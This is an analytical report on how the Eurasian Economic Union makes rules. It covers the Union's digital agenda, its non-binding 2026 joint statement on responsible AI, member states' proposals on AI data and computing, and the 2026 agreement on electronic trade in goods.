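# Common AI and digital rules in the Eurasian Economic Union after 2025

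## How the Union makes rules and what it planned for 2025 and 2030

The Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU, or the Union) joins Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia in a common market. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia signed its founding treaty in Astana on 29 May 2014. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2015, according to the United Nations' registered copy of the *Treaty on the Eurasian Economic Union* (2014). Armenia and Kyrgyzstan joined that year. The members apply one external customs tariff, charge no customs duties on trade with each other, and aim for free movement of goods, services, capital and labour.

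The Union took up digital policy a few years after trade policy. Its members adopted a digital agenda in 2017. On 29 May 2026 they adopted a joint statement on responsible AI development (the Joint Statement), and on 7 August they signed an agreement on electronic trade in goods (the e-trade agreement). Because of the way the Union makes its rules, these texts differ sharply in what they oblige a government to do.

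### The bodies and the need for consensus

The heads of state set the Union's strategy in its highest body, the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council (the Supreme Council), which meets at least once a year. The prime ministers meet at least twice a year in the Eurasian Intergovernmental Council (the Intergovernmental Council) and oversee how members carry out the Treaty. The Eurasian Economic Commission (the Commission), based in Moscow, is the permanent executive. Its two tiers are a Council, to which each member sends a deputy prime minister, and a Board, which handles daily business.

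The Union makes almost all its decisions by consensus. Article 13 of the *Treaty on Eurasian Economic Union* (2014), in the English version from the World Trade Institute (WTI) in Bern, sets this rule for the Supreme Council, and Articles 17 and 18 apply it to the Intergovernmental Council and the Council of the Commission. One government can therefore block a measure at any of these levels. Only the Board can outvote a member, by a two-thirds majority, and it too needs consensus on sensitive issues listed by the Supreme Council. A government that dislikes a Commission decision can ask the prime ministers to cancel or amend it. If they cannot agree, the matter goes to the heads of state.

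Armenia's membership of the Union is in dispute. On 29 May 2026 the presidents of the other four states signed a statement about Armenia's moves towards joining the European Union. They asked for a report by December 2026 on the consequences of suspending the Treaty for Armenia, according to the text published by the Azerbaijani news agency Trend (2026). The report, made public in October, argues that the other members may suspend the Treaty until Armenia holds a referendum on its choice of union, according to Feshchuk (2026), in *В ЕАЭС предупредили о последствиях приостановки членства Армении*. Kommersant's *В ЕАЭС допустили приостановку членства Армении до референдума* (2026) adds that the other members do not want Armenia to leave altogether. By mid-November, Armenia's finance minister, Vahe Hovhannisyan, had rejected the legal arguments as unfounded, according to ARKA's *Armenia deems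 legal arguments in EAEU report on potential suspension*. Under a narrow exception to consensus in Article 13, a state that has declared its intent to leave has no vote on ending its membership. The exception does not cover suspending a state that has made no such declaration.

### What each kind of document obliges a state to do

Under Article 6, Union law consists of the Treaty, other treaties among the members, the Union's treaties with third parties, and the decisions and dispositions of the three bodies. "Disposition" is the Treaty's term for an organizational or administrative act. The list does not include recommendations or political statements.

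| Instrument | Who adopts it | What it obliges a state to do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or agreement within the Union | The member states | Comply with it and bring national law into line | After the states complete their domestic procedures, usually ratification |
| Decision | Supreme Council, Intergovernmental Council or Commission | Carry out a binding rule | For the two councils of leaders, through each state's own legal procedure; for the Commission, directly, and as a rule no sooner than 30 days after publication |
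| Disposition or instruction | The same bodies | Complete an organizational task, such as preparing a report or plan | Usually on adoption |
| Recommendation | Commission | Nothing; it is advice | It has no binding effect |
| Declaration or joint statement | Heads of state | Nothing enforceable; it is a political commitment | It has no binding effect |

The Treaty prevails over every other text. Treaties within the Union prevail over decisions, and decisions by the heads of state prevail over those by the prime ministers or the Commission. Commission decisions have direct effect under Annex 1 to the Treaty, which is the Commission's statute.

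The prime ministers signed six documents at their meeting in Cholpon-Ata, Kyrgyzstan, on 7 August 2026, according to *Премьеры стран ЕАЭС подписали документы по итогам межправсовета* (Mislivskaya, 2026). Three were agreements on electronic trade, the recognition of academic titles, and the admission of brokers and dealers to each other's exchanges. The other three were dispositions, which are weaker instruments, and one of them only set the time and place of the next meeting.

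Pavlova, an official in the Eurasian Economic Commission's legal department, complains in *Евразийский экономический путь* that treaties and amending protocols spend years in national procedures after signing, and that some of their aims are out of date by the end. The Joint Statement avoided that wait because it creates no legal duty. The Commission describes it as "strategic, framework-based" in *EAEU leaders adopted joint statement on responsible AI development*.

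### Powers over AI, data and platforms

The Treaty gives the Commission no power over AI, data or digital platforms as such. Article 5 limits the Union's jurisdiction to what the Treaty and other treaties among the members grant it. In the rest of the economy, the members only "seek to" align their policies. The Commission's fields, listed in Annex 1 as signed in 2014, include customs, technical regulation, competition, public procurement, trade in services and intellectual property, but not AI, data or platforms.

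The Union's authority varies even within the listed fields. Article 2 distinguishes three degrees of joint policy, from weakest to strongest. A *coordinated* policy means cooperation based on common approaches. An *agreed* policy involves harmonization, which the Treaty defines as making national laws "similar (comparable)". Under a *common* policy, members apply unified rules, and Union bodies can issue binding decisions to that end.

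Article 23 comes closest to giving the Union power to make digital rules. It commits the members to an agreed policy on electronic communication and information technologies. The purpose, stated in the same sentence of WTI's text, is to coordinate public information resources and systems, and most of the article concerns data exchange between authorities. It would be hard to base a general AI law on this article, even though the phrase about information technologies might seem to cover AI when read on its own.

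The heads of state took a similarly narrow view in 2017, when they approved the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's *Об Основных направлениях реализации цифровой повестки Евразийского экономического союза до 2025 года* (2017), the digital agenda to 2025. They agreed that each member makes its own policy on digitalization, communications and the security of its information space, and that the agenda must not interfere with national digital policy. They also agreed that joint projects outside the fields of the Treaty would need a Treaty amendment or a new treaty. This position is close to what the members now call digital sovereignty, a state's claim to decide for itself which digital systems, data rules and platforms apply on its territory.

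The Union's remaining powers over AI and digital business are indirect. Under Article 31 the members apply uniform safety and effectiveness requirements to medical devices, so a diagnostic device that contains AI would have to meet them like any other device. Competition rules for cross-border markets could apply to a large platform as a market participant, and customs rules apply to the parcels that online shops send. The Union has less power over services. Article 38 provides for coordination of services trade with third countries but rules out "any supranational jurisdiction", so the Commission could not use it to set terms for a foreign company selling AI services in all five states.

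### The digital agenda of 2017

The Supreme Council adopted the digital agenda as Decision No. 12 of 11 October 2017, after a statement and a first decision on the subject in December 2016. As a decision, the agenda is part of Union law, but it imposes only modest duties. Governments were to examine joint initiatives with the Commission and report to the next summit. The Commission was to coordinate the work and draft a procedure for handling proposals.

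An annex sets six priorities for such initiatives:

- digital tracing of goods, services and digital assets
- digital trade
- digital transport corridors
- digital industrial cooperation
- an agreement on the circulation of data, including the protection of personal data
- a system of regulatory sandboxes, meaning agreed regimes for piloting new solutions and the rules for them

AI appears only as an example, alongside big-data processing, of the technologies on which companies might build "digital assets". None of the priorities or deadlines concern AI.

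The agenda had three stages. By 2019 the members were to model the changes, develop the first initiatives and launch priority projects. By 2022 they were to form the institutions of a digital economy, and by 2025 to carry out projects for whole "digital ecosystems". Two interested members were enough to start examining an initiative, but projects were subject to the consensus rule and needed the approval of all five.

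Experts who worked on the plan in 2016 and 2017 estimated that joint digital work could supply 11 per cent of the total growth in the members' combined GDP expected by 2025, nearly twice what they expected from digital development without a joint agenda. They also projected a 66.4 per cent rise in employment in information and communication technology. These forecasts of potential relied partly on the growth of a data industry, and the priority closest to that was an agreement the members had yet to draft.

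### The Strategic Directions of 2020

Three years later, on 11 December 2020, the leaders made digital policy part of a much wider programme by approving the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's *Strategic Directions for Developing the Eurasian Economic Integration until 2025* (2020) (the Strategic Directions). The cover of the English text numbers the act Decision No. 11, but the Eurasian Economic Commission's web page on the programme, *Strategic Directions for Developing the Eurasian Economic Integration until 2025*, and Pavlova both give No. 12, which is probably right. The programme has 11 directions and 332 measures and mechanisms, according to the Commission's *Heads of EAEU States gave high appraisal of Strategy-2025 implementation rate* (2022). The Council of the Commission added an action plan by disposition on 5 April 2021.

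Most of the digital measures are in Direction 5, which contains none on AI. The wording of the measures shows how much the members were willing to commit to. They undertook the "development and adoption" of an act recognizing electronic signatures in cross-border exchanges, but only in spheres that they would determine. They promised to adopt a road map for e-commerce. They committed to "elaborating" a treaty on data circulation and personal data protection, but did not mention signing one. They promised only to examine the possibility of regulatory sandboxes.

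Pavlova, writing from inside the Commission, raises a legal objection. She argues that where the action plan calls for a binding act of a Union body, the Treaty must first give that body the power to adopt it, and that for some measures the Treaty does not. The Commission's rules of procedure support her point, since they require a draft act to cite the provision that authorizes it. She proposes amending the Treaty quickly. The leaders signed a large package of amendments in June 2025. The Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council* lists technical regulation, electricity, competition and financial markets among the subjects covered, though the list is not exhaustive. None of the listed amendments would give the Commission a general power over digital matters.

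### What the members delivered by 2026

The leaders reviewed the results in Astana on 29 May 2026, at the summit that adopted the Joint Statement. Four presidents attended and Armenia sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's meeting*. Daniyar Imanaliev, the Commission's minister for integration, said in its *Outcome of Strategy 2025 were summarized* that over five years the Commission and the members had prepared 18 international treaties and agreements, and Union bodies had approved about 500 acts.

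Those numbers count documents and don't measure whether trade or data moves more easily. A treaty that officials have "prepared" may still await signature or ratification. The programme had also shown signs of trouble. In September 2025, with four months left, officials set aside for higher-level review some implementation issues that needed "special attention", the Eurasian Economic Commission reported.

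The job search system Work Without Borders is the clearest success among the individual promises. The leaders had listed its creation under labour migration, and it was running by mid-2025, according to *Development of Strategic Directions for Eurasian Economic Integration Through 2025* (2025), a summary on a Kazakh government site of the report on the programme's fourth year. The same summary reports that the members took measures to digitalize public procurement, but gives too little detail to show how complete they are.

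Article 23 provides for the Union's integrated information system, which links national authorities' databases. The system was already late before the programme began. In 2020 the leaders were still promising to complete it, and they ordered an analysis of the causes of "violating the deadline" for launching its shared processes.

Work on e-commerce also fell behind schedule. The members adopted the road map but had more difficulty carrying it out. "There have been challenges along the way," President Lukashenko of Belarus told the other leaders in December 2025, according to BelTA's *Lukashenko identifies core topic for digitalization in EAEU* (2025). The e-trade agreement followed in August 2026, seven months after the programme ended. Strictly speaking, the agreement was not overdue, since the Strategic Directions promised a road map and common approaches, not a treaty.

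The data treaty is the most doubtful case. The leaders made it a priority in 2017, and it was a listed measure in 2020, but it is missing from the achievements in the mid-2025 summary and from the Commission's list of outcomes for the May 2026 summit. These accounts give no sign that a treaty was signed, but they do not prove that the members dropped it. The members had promised only to draw up a text, and drafting could continue without a signature.

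### The Eurasian Economic Path and the years after 2025

The Union's current plan is a declaration, "The Eurasian Economic Path", which sets goals to 2030 and a vision to 2045. The heads of state signed it in St Petersburg on 25 December 2023, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's meeting on December 25, 2023* (2023). Some accounts date it to May 2023, when it was only a proposal. President Putin, who chaired the Supreme Council that year, had suggested drafting new planning documents for 2030 and even 2045, and business representatives took up the idea with him in late May.

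Being a declaration, it has less legal force than either of the earlier programmes, which the Supreme Council adopted as decisions. Pavlova summarizes its six directions:

- a common market for key goods and resources
- cooperation in industry and technology
- transport and logistics
- a common financial market
- fields with "integration potential", such as tourism and medicine
- the Union's role as a centre of economic attraction abroad

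None of the directions in her summary is specifically digital. The closest is technological development, and she notes that the Treaty gives the Union no legal basis for full cooperation in science and education.

The leaders took two years to turn the declaration into tasks. They ordered an implementation plan at the same December 2023 summit, according to BelTA's *Declaration on EAEU development until 2030 and 2045 passed at St Petersburg* (2023). A year later, the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcomes of Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's Meeting on December 26, 2024* (2024) listed no such plan among the results. TASS's *Integration into EAEU should be based on development declaration until 2045* reported Putin's announcement on 21 December 2025 that the leaders would approve a road map that day. APP's *EAEU adopts action plan extending to 2045* confirmed that they then signed it in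 St Petersburg. The Council of the Commission began work on it on 30 January 2026. BelTA's report of that meeting, *Belarus’ vice premier comments on outcomes of EEC Council meeting* (2026), adds to the confusion over dates by placing the declaration's approval in 2025, the year of the road map.

The last stage of the 2017 digital agenda ended in 2025, and it is less clear what replaced it. The Commission's published outcomes for the summits of December 2024 and May 2026 do not include a new agenda, though the members could have put digital tasks in the road map or adopted a separate programme at a lower level.

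The push on AI came from Kazakhstan, which took over the chairmanship of the Union's bodies in 2026. In *Address by K.K. Tokayev, President of the Republic of Kazakhstan*, the president told the other leaders that they would start carrying out the declaration that year, and proposed several priorities for the chairmanship. The first was AI "as a new tool for developing economic integration". Officials prepared the Joint Statement to advance those priorities, and the leaders adopted it in Astana that May.

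## The 2026 joint statement on AI and the proposals around it

### From proposal to adoption

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed a joint statement on AI in an address to the other leaders in December 2025, shortly before his country took over the chairmanship. He suggested signing it on the sidelines of the 2026 Eurasian Economic Forum, the Union's annual conference, and offered to share Kazakhstan's experience of AI and digital regulation. He also wanted the Union to use AI in its own work, for example to forecast trade flows and assess the effect of customs tariffs, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Outlines EAEU Agenda Ahead of Kazakhstan’s 2026 Chairmanship*. The Commission could probably do that without new legal powers, since it would only be using AI for analysis it already carries out.

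Officials were already drafting the joint statement when the prime ministers met in Shymkent, Kazakhstan, on 26 and 27 March 2026. Anton Alekseyev, Belarus's deputy minister of communications, told journalists there that Belarusian experts were helping to improve the text. He said experts at Belarus's National Academy of Sciences knew how to negotiate such documents because the academy had drafted a model law (a non-binding template) for the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to his ministry's *В ЕАЭС готовят заявление о развитии искусственного интеллекта*. Armenia's deputy prime minister, Mher Grigoryan, backed the initiative at the same meeting, according to ARKA's *Armenia adheres to the principle of open and transparent development of AI* (2026).

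By early May, Bakytzhan Sagintayev, who chairs the Commission's Board, had told Tokayev at a meeting that the draft joint statement was almost ready, according to ANKASAM's *Work on the EAEU Joint Statement on the Responsible Development of AI*. Trend reported that he said the statement would define the main areas of cooperation on AI across the economy.

The leaders adopted the statement in Astana on 29 May at the Supreme Council meeting rather than at the previous day's forum, which gave it more political weight but no legal force. Armenia joined the AI statement, although the other four presidents signed their own statement that day on Armenia's moves towards the European Union.

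### What the leaders agreed

TASS quotes two passages from the statement and reports that the full text is on the Kremlin's website. The Eurasian Economic Commission's summary covers a wider range of subjects. Neither account mentions a deadline, a budget, a body responsible for follow-up or a promise to change national law. None of the provisions creates a legal duty, and most would be hard to enforce even in a treaty.

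| Subject | What the leaders agreed | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Digital sovereignty | They confirmed that it belongs to the member states | Governments keep a freedom they already had |
| Objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics | They support developing and using AI in line with these principles | Governments can cite the principles, but the published accounts give no test for a breach |
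| Barriers in the internal market | They set guidelines for preventing new ones | A government can object politically to a new barrier; a legal complaint would need another basis |
| Joint projects | They want to carry out projects together | Each project still needs partners, money and an agreement |
| Regulatory experience | They want to exchange it | Each government chooses what to share |
| Technological and production chains | They want to cooperate in them | Companies and governments have to arrange this themselves |
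| United Nations (UN) principles | They took the principles of responsible AI promoted within the UN as one guideline | The principles offer a common reference but gain no new legal force |

In the second passage that TASS quotes, the members support the "inclusive, safe, and responsible application" of AI in their economies "based on decisions adopted by the member nations". This most naturally means that each government decides for itself where and how to use AI, though it could also cover decisions that the members take together. Either way, nothing changes without a further decision, and the leaders did not promise to make one.

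"Non-discrimination" can also be read in more than one way. In writing on AI ethics, it usually means that a system should not treat people unfairly because of traits such as sex or ethnicity, while in trade law it means that a government should not treat foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones. The ethical meaning is more likely here, because the sentence quoted by TASS is about how members develop and introduce AI, and the word appears between "objectivity" and "ethics". A company seeking equal access to another member's market would do better to rely on the provision about barriers.

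That provision could conflict with digital sovereignty. If one member required its hospitals to run diagnostic AI only on a domestic platform, a developer in another member state would call this a new barrier, while the first government would call it an exercise of digital sovereignty. The Commission's summary includes both ideas but does not indicate which should prevail. The developer could still turn to the Treaty's existing rules on medical devices, competition or public procurement, but the Joint Statement would add only a political argument.

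The reference to the UN has a similar weakness. The Commission does not say which UN texts the leaders had in mind. One obvious candidate is the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which is itself non-binding. The reference might still help officials who need a shared vocabulary, because it points to principles that no single member wrote.

### Press claims about the text

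Some reports credit the leaders with more than the official accounts support. Kalak's *EAEU countries adopt declaration on responsible artificial intelligence* reports that the statement covers preventing the use of AI for military purposes, and that the members will try to stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass destruction. The Commission's summary includes nothing on military use, and the passages TASS quotes concern AI technologies in general and their use in "economic sectors". A military clause would also be surprising in a union whose Treaty is about economic integration. Kalak's article mixes the contents of the statement with what participants discussed, including a hope for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the military point may come from those discussions. It should not be treated as part of the text without support from an official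 account.

Only the heads of the member states probably adopted the statement. The Eurasian Economic Commission and TASS both attribute the adoption to them alone, although 24KZ's *AI and digital economy take center stage at EAEU forum in Astana* reports that observer states adopted it too. Uzbekistan, Cuba and Iran did send representatives to the summit as observers, according to the Commission's list of outcomes.

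ARKA's *Armenia supports initiatives for responsible AI development within the EAEU* (2026) reports Grigoryan as saying that the document contains general principles of ethics, security and transparency. The official accounts mention ethics and safety but not transparency, so his description is harder to judge. He also made his own recommendations, which went further than anything the Commission lists: a clear legal framework, algorithms that people can explain and audit, and human oversight of decisions.

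### Proposals for data, standards and computing

The leaders were more specific in their speeches than in the text they adopted. At the forum on 28 May, President Lukashenko of Belarus proposed a common Eurasian space for industrial and consumer data that developers could securely use to train AI. He also wanted joint digital platforms for each industry, with ready-made software for tasks such as forecasting demand, and common standards for certifying AI. The Astana Times reported these proposals in *President Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Integration at Eurasian Economic Forum*.

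Kazakhstan's vice minister for AI, Dmitry Moon, told 24KZ that if the members pooled their farming data, research institutes could train models suited to local soil and climate, and their advice could raise crop yields by 5 per cent. That figure is a hope rather than a measured result. His example shows why a small country might want a common data space, since its own records may be too few to train a good model.

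Lukashenko said that the legal and technological tools for a single digital ecosystem already exist, but the Union's record gives reason to doubt this. A common data space would need rules on who may use the data, for what purpose and how personal information is protected. The long-planned data treaty could have set these rules, but it apparently remains unsigned. Moon's farming project might avoid part of this difficulty if it used only data on soil, weather and harvests, but the consumer data that Lukashenko mentioned would still require protection for personal information.

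Common certification standards look more achievable, at least for physical goods. The Commission already handles technical regulation, so the members could add AI requirements to the rules for a particular kind of product. Standards look harder to set for AI services sold online, because the Commission's powers over services are weaker. Lukashenko's proposal, as reported, does not distinguish between physical goods and online services.

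President Japarov of Kyrgyzstan called for joint AI models, common computing capacity and data centres, so that the members would be "not just users, but equal architects" of digital policy, The Astana Times reported. This would mostly require money, chips and electricity. A few members could start without a Union-wide rule on AI, but they would have to agree on who pays, where the equipment is located and who can use it.

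The Commission put a related idea on the forum's programme. Ministers and development bank officials were to discuss shared infrastructure for testing, validating and scaling up AI systems, and to consider support from the Eurasian Development Bank's Digital Initiatives Fund, according to the Eurasian Economic Forum's *EEF 2026* (2026). The discussion covered data governance and common standards, according to Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry's *First Deputy Minister of High-Tech Industry Gevorg Mantashyan Presents Armenia's Approaches* (2026). Neither account mentions a decision to fund or build anything.

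### Russia's offer and the question of dependence

Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin proposed a quicker route on 27 March at the Digital Qazaqstan forum, where he offered the other members the use of AI systems that Russian companies have already built. The Russian developers would adapt the systems to each partner's national circumstances and provide engineering support, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026). Mishustin cited the voice assistant Alice as a Russian system that takes account of its users' language and culture.

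Mishustin also proposed joint projects in driverless freight, farming and deliveries to remote regions. He said about 100 autonomous trucks operate on Russia's M-11 motorway and Central Ring Road, and that they covered more than 10 million kilometres on pilot routes in 2025. To run such a truck from Russia into Kazakhstan, however, operators would need both countries to accept its safety tests and agree on who is liable for an accident.

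The offer does not fully match what the other leaders want. Lukashenko said that shared software should not depend on "external providers". He probably meant providers from outside the Union, in which case Russian systems would be acceptable. Japarov's demand to be an equal architect is harder to satisfy with a product that Russian engineers design and maintain. Adapting a Russian model to Kyrgyz would help people in Kyrgyzstan use it, but would not by itself give their government any control over how the developer trains or updates it.

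The members' industries also differ widely in how automated they are. Russia has 35 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, Kazakhstan has 10, and Armenia, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan have five each, according to Commission figures in Poloskova's *ЕАЭС может создать свою модель роботизации* (2026). The world average is 177. Robot density is only a rough guide to a country's ability to use AI, but the gap suggests that equal partnership in industrial projects would take deliberate effort. Tokayev told the forum that new technologies should not cause "digital gaps" between the members.

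Nothing in the official accounts of the Union's statement would prevent member governments from also looking for partners elsewhere. Kazakhstan has joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, a joint statement signed in Washington that favours "pro-innovation regulation" and support for start-ups, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

### What has happened since May

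In Shymkent, Alekseyev called the planned statement an "institutional basis" and said that legislative acts should then set the directions for introducing AI, the technologies to use and the terms of joint digital projects. He did not specify whether he meant national laws or acts of the Union. The difference matters because each national parliament can pass an AI law by itself, while a general AI law for the Union would need a new treaty or an amendment to the existing one.

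There is little sign of either kind of follow-up at Union level. When the prime ministers met in Cholpon-Ata on 7 August, none of the three agreements they signed was about AI. BelTA's *EAEU heads of government sign cooperation documents in Cholpon-Ata* (2026) does not list AI among the topics discussed, although the prime ministers did discuss tracing imported goods and digitizing rail freight. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Eurasian Intergovernmental Council Meeting Held in Cholpon-Ata* mentions the Joint Statement, but only as a means of strengthening cooperation and exchanging good practice.

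The Commission does not appear to have published a plan for carrying out the statement. Officials may be working on one privately, or may have placed some tasks in the road map to 2045. On the public evidence, the data space, certification standards, joint models, shared computing capacity and Russia's offer were all still proposals in late 2026, and the Union had adopted no general legislation on AI. The Commission has gone slightly further in robotics, and Poloskova reports that it has announced its intention to draw up an interstate programme.

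Joint work on AI may start with transport. At the May summit, Tokayev called for a network of digital transport corridors across the Union and for members to connect their information systems, according to The Astana Times' *EAEU Leaders Endorse AI Development and New Trade Initiatives*. In July, President Putin said that AI could help plan the best transport chains and monitor cargo without paper documents, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин: ИИ могут применить для создания оптимальных транспортных цепочек в ЕАЭС* (2026). The Union's two largest members therefore have similar aims for transport, where their authorities already exchange data.

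### Binding rules that already reach AI

The Union has binding rules that apply to some AI products, though they were not written for AI. The clearest example is the requirements for medical devices that the Council of the Commission adopted in Decision No. 27 of 12 February 2016. Such general requirements may leave difficult questions open, such as when a model update changes a device enough that the manufacturer must have it reassessed.

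The Union's binding customs law deals more with automation than with AI. The Customs Code, in force since 2018, allows information systems to register declarations and release goods without an official taking part. An authority might use AI in such a system, but the Code does not require it.

The Eurasian Economic Commission has studied the use of AI in a "single window", a system through which traders submit all their documents at one point, but has not regulated it. In December 2025 its Board considered a review of how other countries use AI in these systems. The review drew on material from the World Customs Organization, China, the Netherlands and Singapore, according to the Commission's *EEC learned global approaches to AI and Single Window Mechanism* (2025). It is part of a series published every two years, and earlier editions covered technologies such as blockchain and big data. The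 review is not binding on members.

### Is it useful to agree on principles first?

The Joint Statement is not binding, and its vagueness makes this weakness worse. A political promise can still put pressure on a government if it includes something that lets others see when it has been broken, such as a target date or a duty to report. The published accounts of the statement contain neither. TASS's *EAEU leaders adopt declaration on responsible AI development* quotes Tokayev as saying that the statement "creates the institutional framework" for a new stage of the Union's development. That is too generous, since the official accounts mention no new institution, procedure or power.

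The members had few alternatives in 2026. A binding treaty on AI would most likely have spent years in national procedures, while the statement took about five months. It also came while the members were still working out their own approaches to AI, when shared principles have the best chance of influencing national laws. Alexey Vedev, head of the Commission's macroeconomic policy department, links the statement to a need for coordinated rules on AI use, according to Silk Way TV's *AI can become driver of EAEU economic growth*.

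The Union's earlier digital work supports both sides. A modest road map on e-commerce led to a signed agreement, while a data priority written into a binding decision has not led to any known treaty. Whether the members could agree on a specific next document seems to have mattered more than the legal force of the first one.

By that standard, the Joint Statement was a reasonable start, but its value depends on a follow-up that the members have not yet announced. They could begin with something narrower than a general AI law, such as agreeing on how to test AI in medical devices, where the Commission can already make binding rules.

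## Rules for online trade, platforms and data

The agreement on electronic trade in goods will bind the five member governments once it takes effect, unlike the Joint Statement on AI, which is not binding. It covers online sales between member states. Until now, the Union's Treaty and five sets of national law have governed these sales.

### Why a customs union needed an agreement on online sales

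The Union is a customs union, so a parcel from Minsk to Almaty crosses no customs border and the buyer pays no duty on it. But national law mostly determines how long the buyer has to return the goods, which country's courts hear a complaint, and whether a marketplace may charge a foreign seller a higher commission. Each member has its own consumer protection law and enforcement bodies, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Защита прав потребителей в Евразийском экономическом союзе* (2021). At Union level, the members have only an agreed policy on consumer protection.

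The Commission began by issuing advice. *Общие подходы*, an annex to its Board's Recommendation No. 27 of 21 November 2017, sets out common approaches to protecting consumers who buy goods and services remotely.

National rules for online trade then developed separately. In July 2025, Russia adopted a law on the platform economy that takes effect on 1 October 2026. It covers intermediary platforms, including marketplaces and job platforms, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Регулирование рынка маркетплейсов* (2025). If all five members passed such laws, each with its own format for product pages and its own returns procedure, a small shop in Kyrgyzstan would have to learn five systems to sell across the Union. Andrei Slepnev, the Commission's trade minister, gave this risk as the main reason for the agreement, according to Interfax's *EAEU countries agree on draft document setting internal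 common rules on e-commerce*. He worried that the rapid growth of national laws, without a comprehensive Union law, could create barriers.

### From the road map to the signature

The e-commerce road map that the prime ministers approved in autumn 2021 called for a specialized treaty and voluntary e-commerce associations. In May 2022 the leading national associations agreed to create a joint association, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *An agreement has been signed to create a Single Eurasian Internet Trade* (2022).

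Interfax reported that a high-level working group agreed on a draft treaty in December (apparently 2024), but experts were still discussing it when they met at the Commission in Moscow on 17 and 18 July 2025. Askat Bekov, the Commission official who chaired the talks, said the agreement was ready and only the signing date had yet to be set. The plan was to sign by the end of 2025 and begin trading under the new rules in early 2026, according to the news report *EAEU may launch e-trade in 2026* (2025).

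The same report shows that the text was less settled than Bekov suggested. It lists disagreements over consumer protection, electronic documents, the conditions for the circulation of products and the creation of a "unified structure". The Digital Kazakhstan Association, whose chairman, Denis Stepanets, represented Kazakhstan at the talks, gives a similar list in *Expert consultations were held on the draft Agreement on Electronic Trade*. Its list includes "uniform terminology" but not a unified structure.

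The two phrases may refer to the same thing. The usual Russian term for a set of shared definitions literally means "conceptual apparatus", which a translator could easily turn into a "structure". In that case the members were arguing about definitions and had no plan for a new institution. The phrase could also refer to the joint association of 2022, but neither account makes that connection.

Neither account attributes a position to a particular government, but it is not hard to see why these subjects caused trouble:

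- On consumer protection, the members had to choose between the law of the buyer's country, which is easier for the buyer, and that of the seller's country, which is easier for the seller.
- Electronic documents are useful across a border only if the other country accepts the signatures on them.
- The Digital Kazakhstan Association mentions digital goods in particular. An e-book or a computer game can look like a good or a service, and the Union's powers over services are weaker.

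It is also unclear exactly when the negotiators finished. The Council of the Commission approved the draft in early December 2025, according to Kabar's *Daniyar Amangeldiev participates Eurasian Economic Commission Council online meeting* (2025). The Commission announced the approval only on 23 January 2026, in *EEC Council sent draft Agreement on Electronic Commerce to Union countries* (2026), when it said that the draft had gone to the members for the domestic procedures required before signing. The Council may have approved the text in December and sent it out in January. Either way, most of the delay came after the negotiations, because more than six months passed between the announcement and the signing in Cholpon-Ata on 7 August.

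The heads of all five governments attended that meeting, including Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, according to the Russian government's *Заседание Евразийского межправительственного совета в расширенном составе* (2026). Armenia took part despite the dispute over its membership.

### What the members agreed

Russia's economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, gave the most detailed public account of the signed terms to the newspaper Vedomosti. The news agency Prime summarized his remarks in *Россия синхронизирует закон об электронной торговле с правилами стран ЕАЭС* (2026). The terms he described closely match those of the earlier draft.

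The agreement covers sellers, marketplaces and buyers who trade with each other inside the Union. It applies to physical and digital goods and to related services, although its title mentions only "goods". It does not cover an order from a shop in China. The published accounts do not make clear whether a Chinese marketplace has duties under the agreement when it connects a seller in Belarus with a buyer in Kazakhstan.

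Governments may not restrict this trade beyond what the Treaty allows. That exception could be wide, because the Treaty lets members restrict trade on grounds such as protecting human health. At the Cholpon-Ata meeting, Kazakhstan raised its companies' complaints about obstacles to selling poultry and dairy products in partner countries, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. The e-trade agreement will not remove such obstacles just because customers order online.

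National bans on selling particular goods online will also remain. The agreement provides for a register of goods that members' laws ban or restrict from online sale, according to cguarant.ru's *EAEU harmonises e-commerce rules across the Union* (2026). A seller could use it to check, for example, whether a medicine that is legal to sell online at home is also legal to sell that way in the buyer's country.

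Marketplaces must offer equal conditions to sellers and buyers from all five states. Reshetnikov mentioned commissions in particular. A marketplace could presumably still charge more for bulky goods or long deliveries if it applied the same scale to everyone.

Consumers across the Union get the same 14-day return period, although the accounts do not give its starting day. The country where the buyer is located has jurisdiction over disputes, and under the draft its consumer law also applies. Buyers also have a right to seek a settlement before going to court. The draft gave trade associations and consumer societies a role in this, Interfax reported. According to the Eurasian Economic Commission, Slepnev said that protection would be at least as strict online as in traditional trade.

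Sellers will have to follow common rules on public offers, product cards (the pages that describe goods on a marketplace), order information, returns and refunds, but much of the detail is still missing. Reshetnikov explained that not all the provisions apply directly, and that the members left some to later decisions of the Commission because the rules need to be flexible. These decisions have the advantage of not needing ratification, but sellers cannot yet prepare for the new rules by reading the agreement alone.

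The agreement sets out how to use electronic documents, protect data and keep information secure, according to Prime's *В ЕАЭС подписали соглашение об электронной торговле товарами* (2026). It also provides for rules on advertising messages, to limit spam. The public summaries don't include a technical security standard, a deadline for reporting data leaks or a rule on which country a marketplace must store its customers' data in.

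### Tax and customs treatment

The agreement does not appear to change the tax or customs treatment of sales between members. None of the published summaries includes a new rule on value added tax (VAT).

A separate protocol amending the Customs Code sets new customs rules for online purchases from outside the Union. From 1 January 2027 the import duty on such goods will fall from 15 to 5 per cent, while the duty-free threshold will stay at 200 euros, according to Interfax's *New rules regulating cross-border e-commerce in EAEU entering into force* (2026). The protocol also creates a special customs declaration for these goods and a new kind of company, the e-commerce operator.

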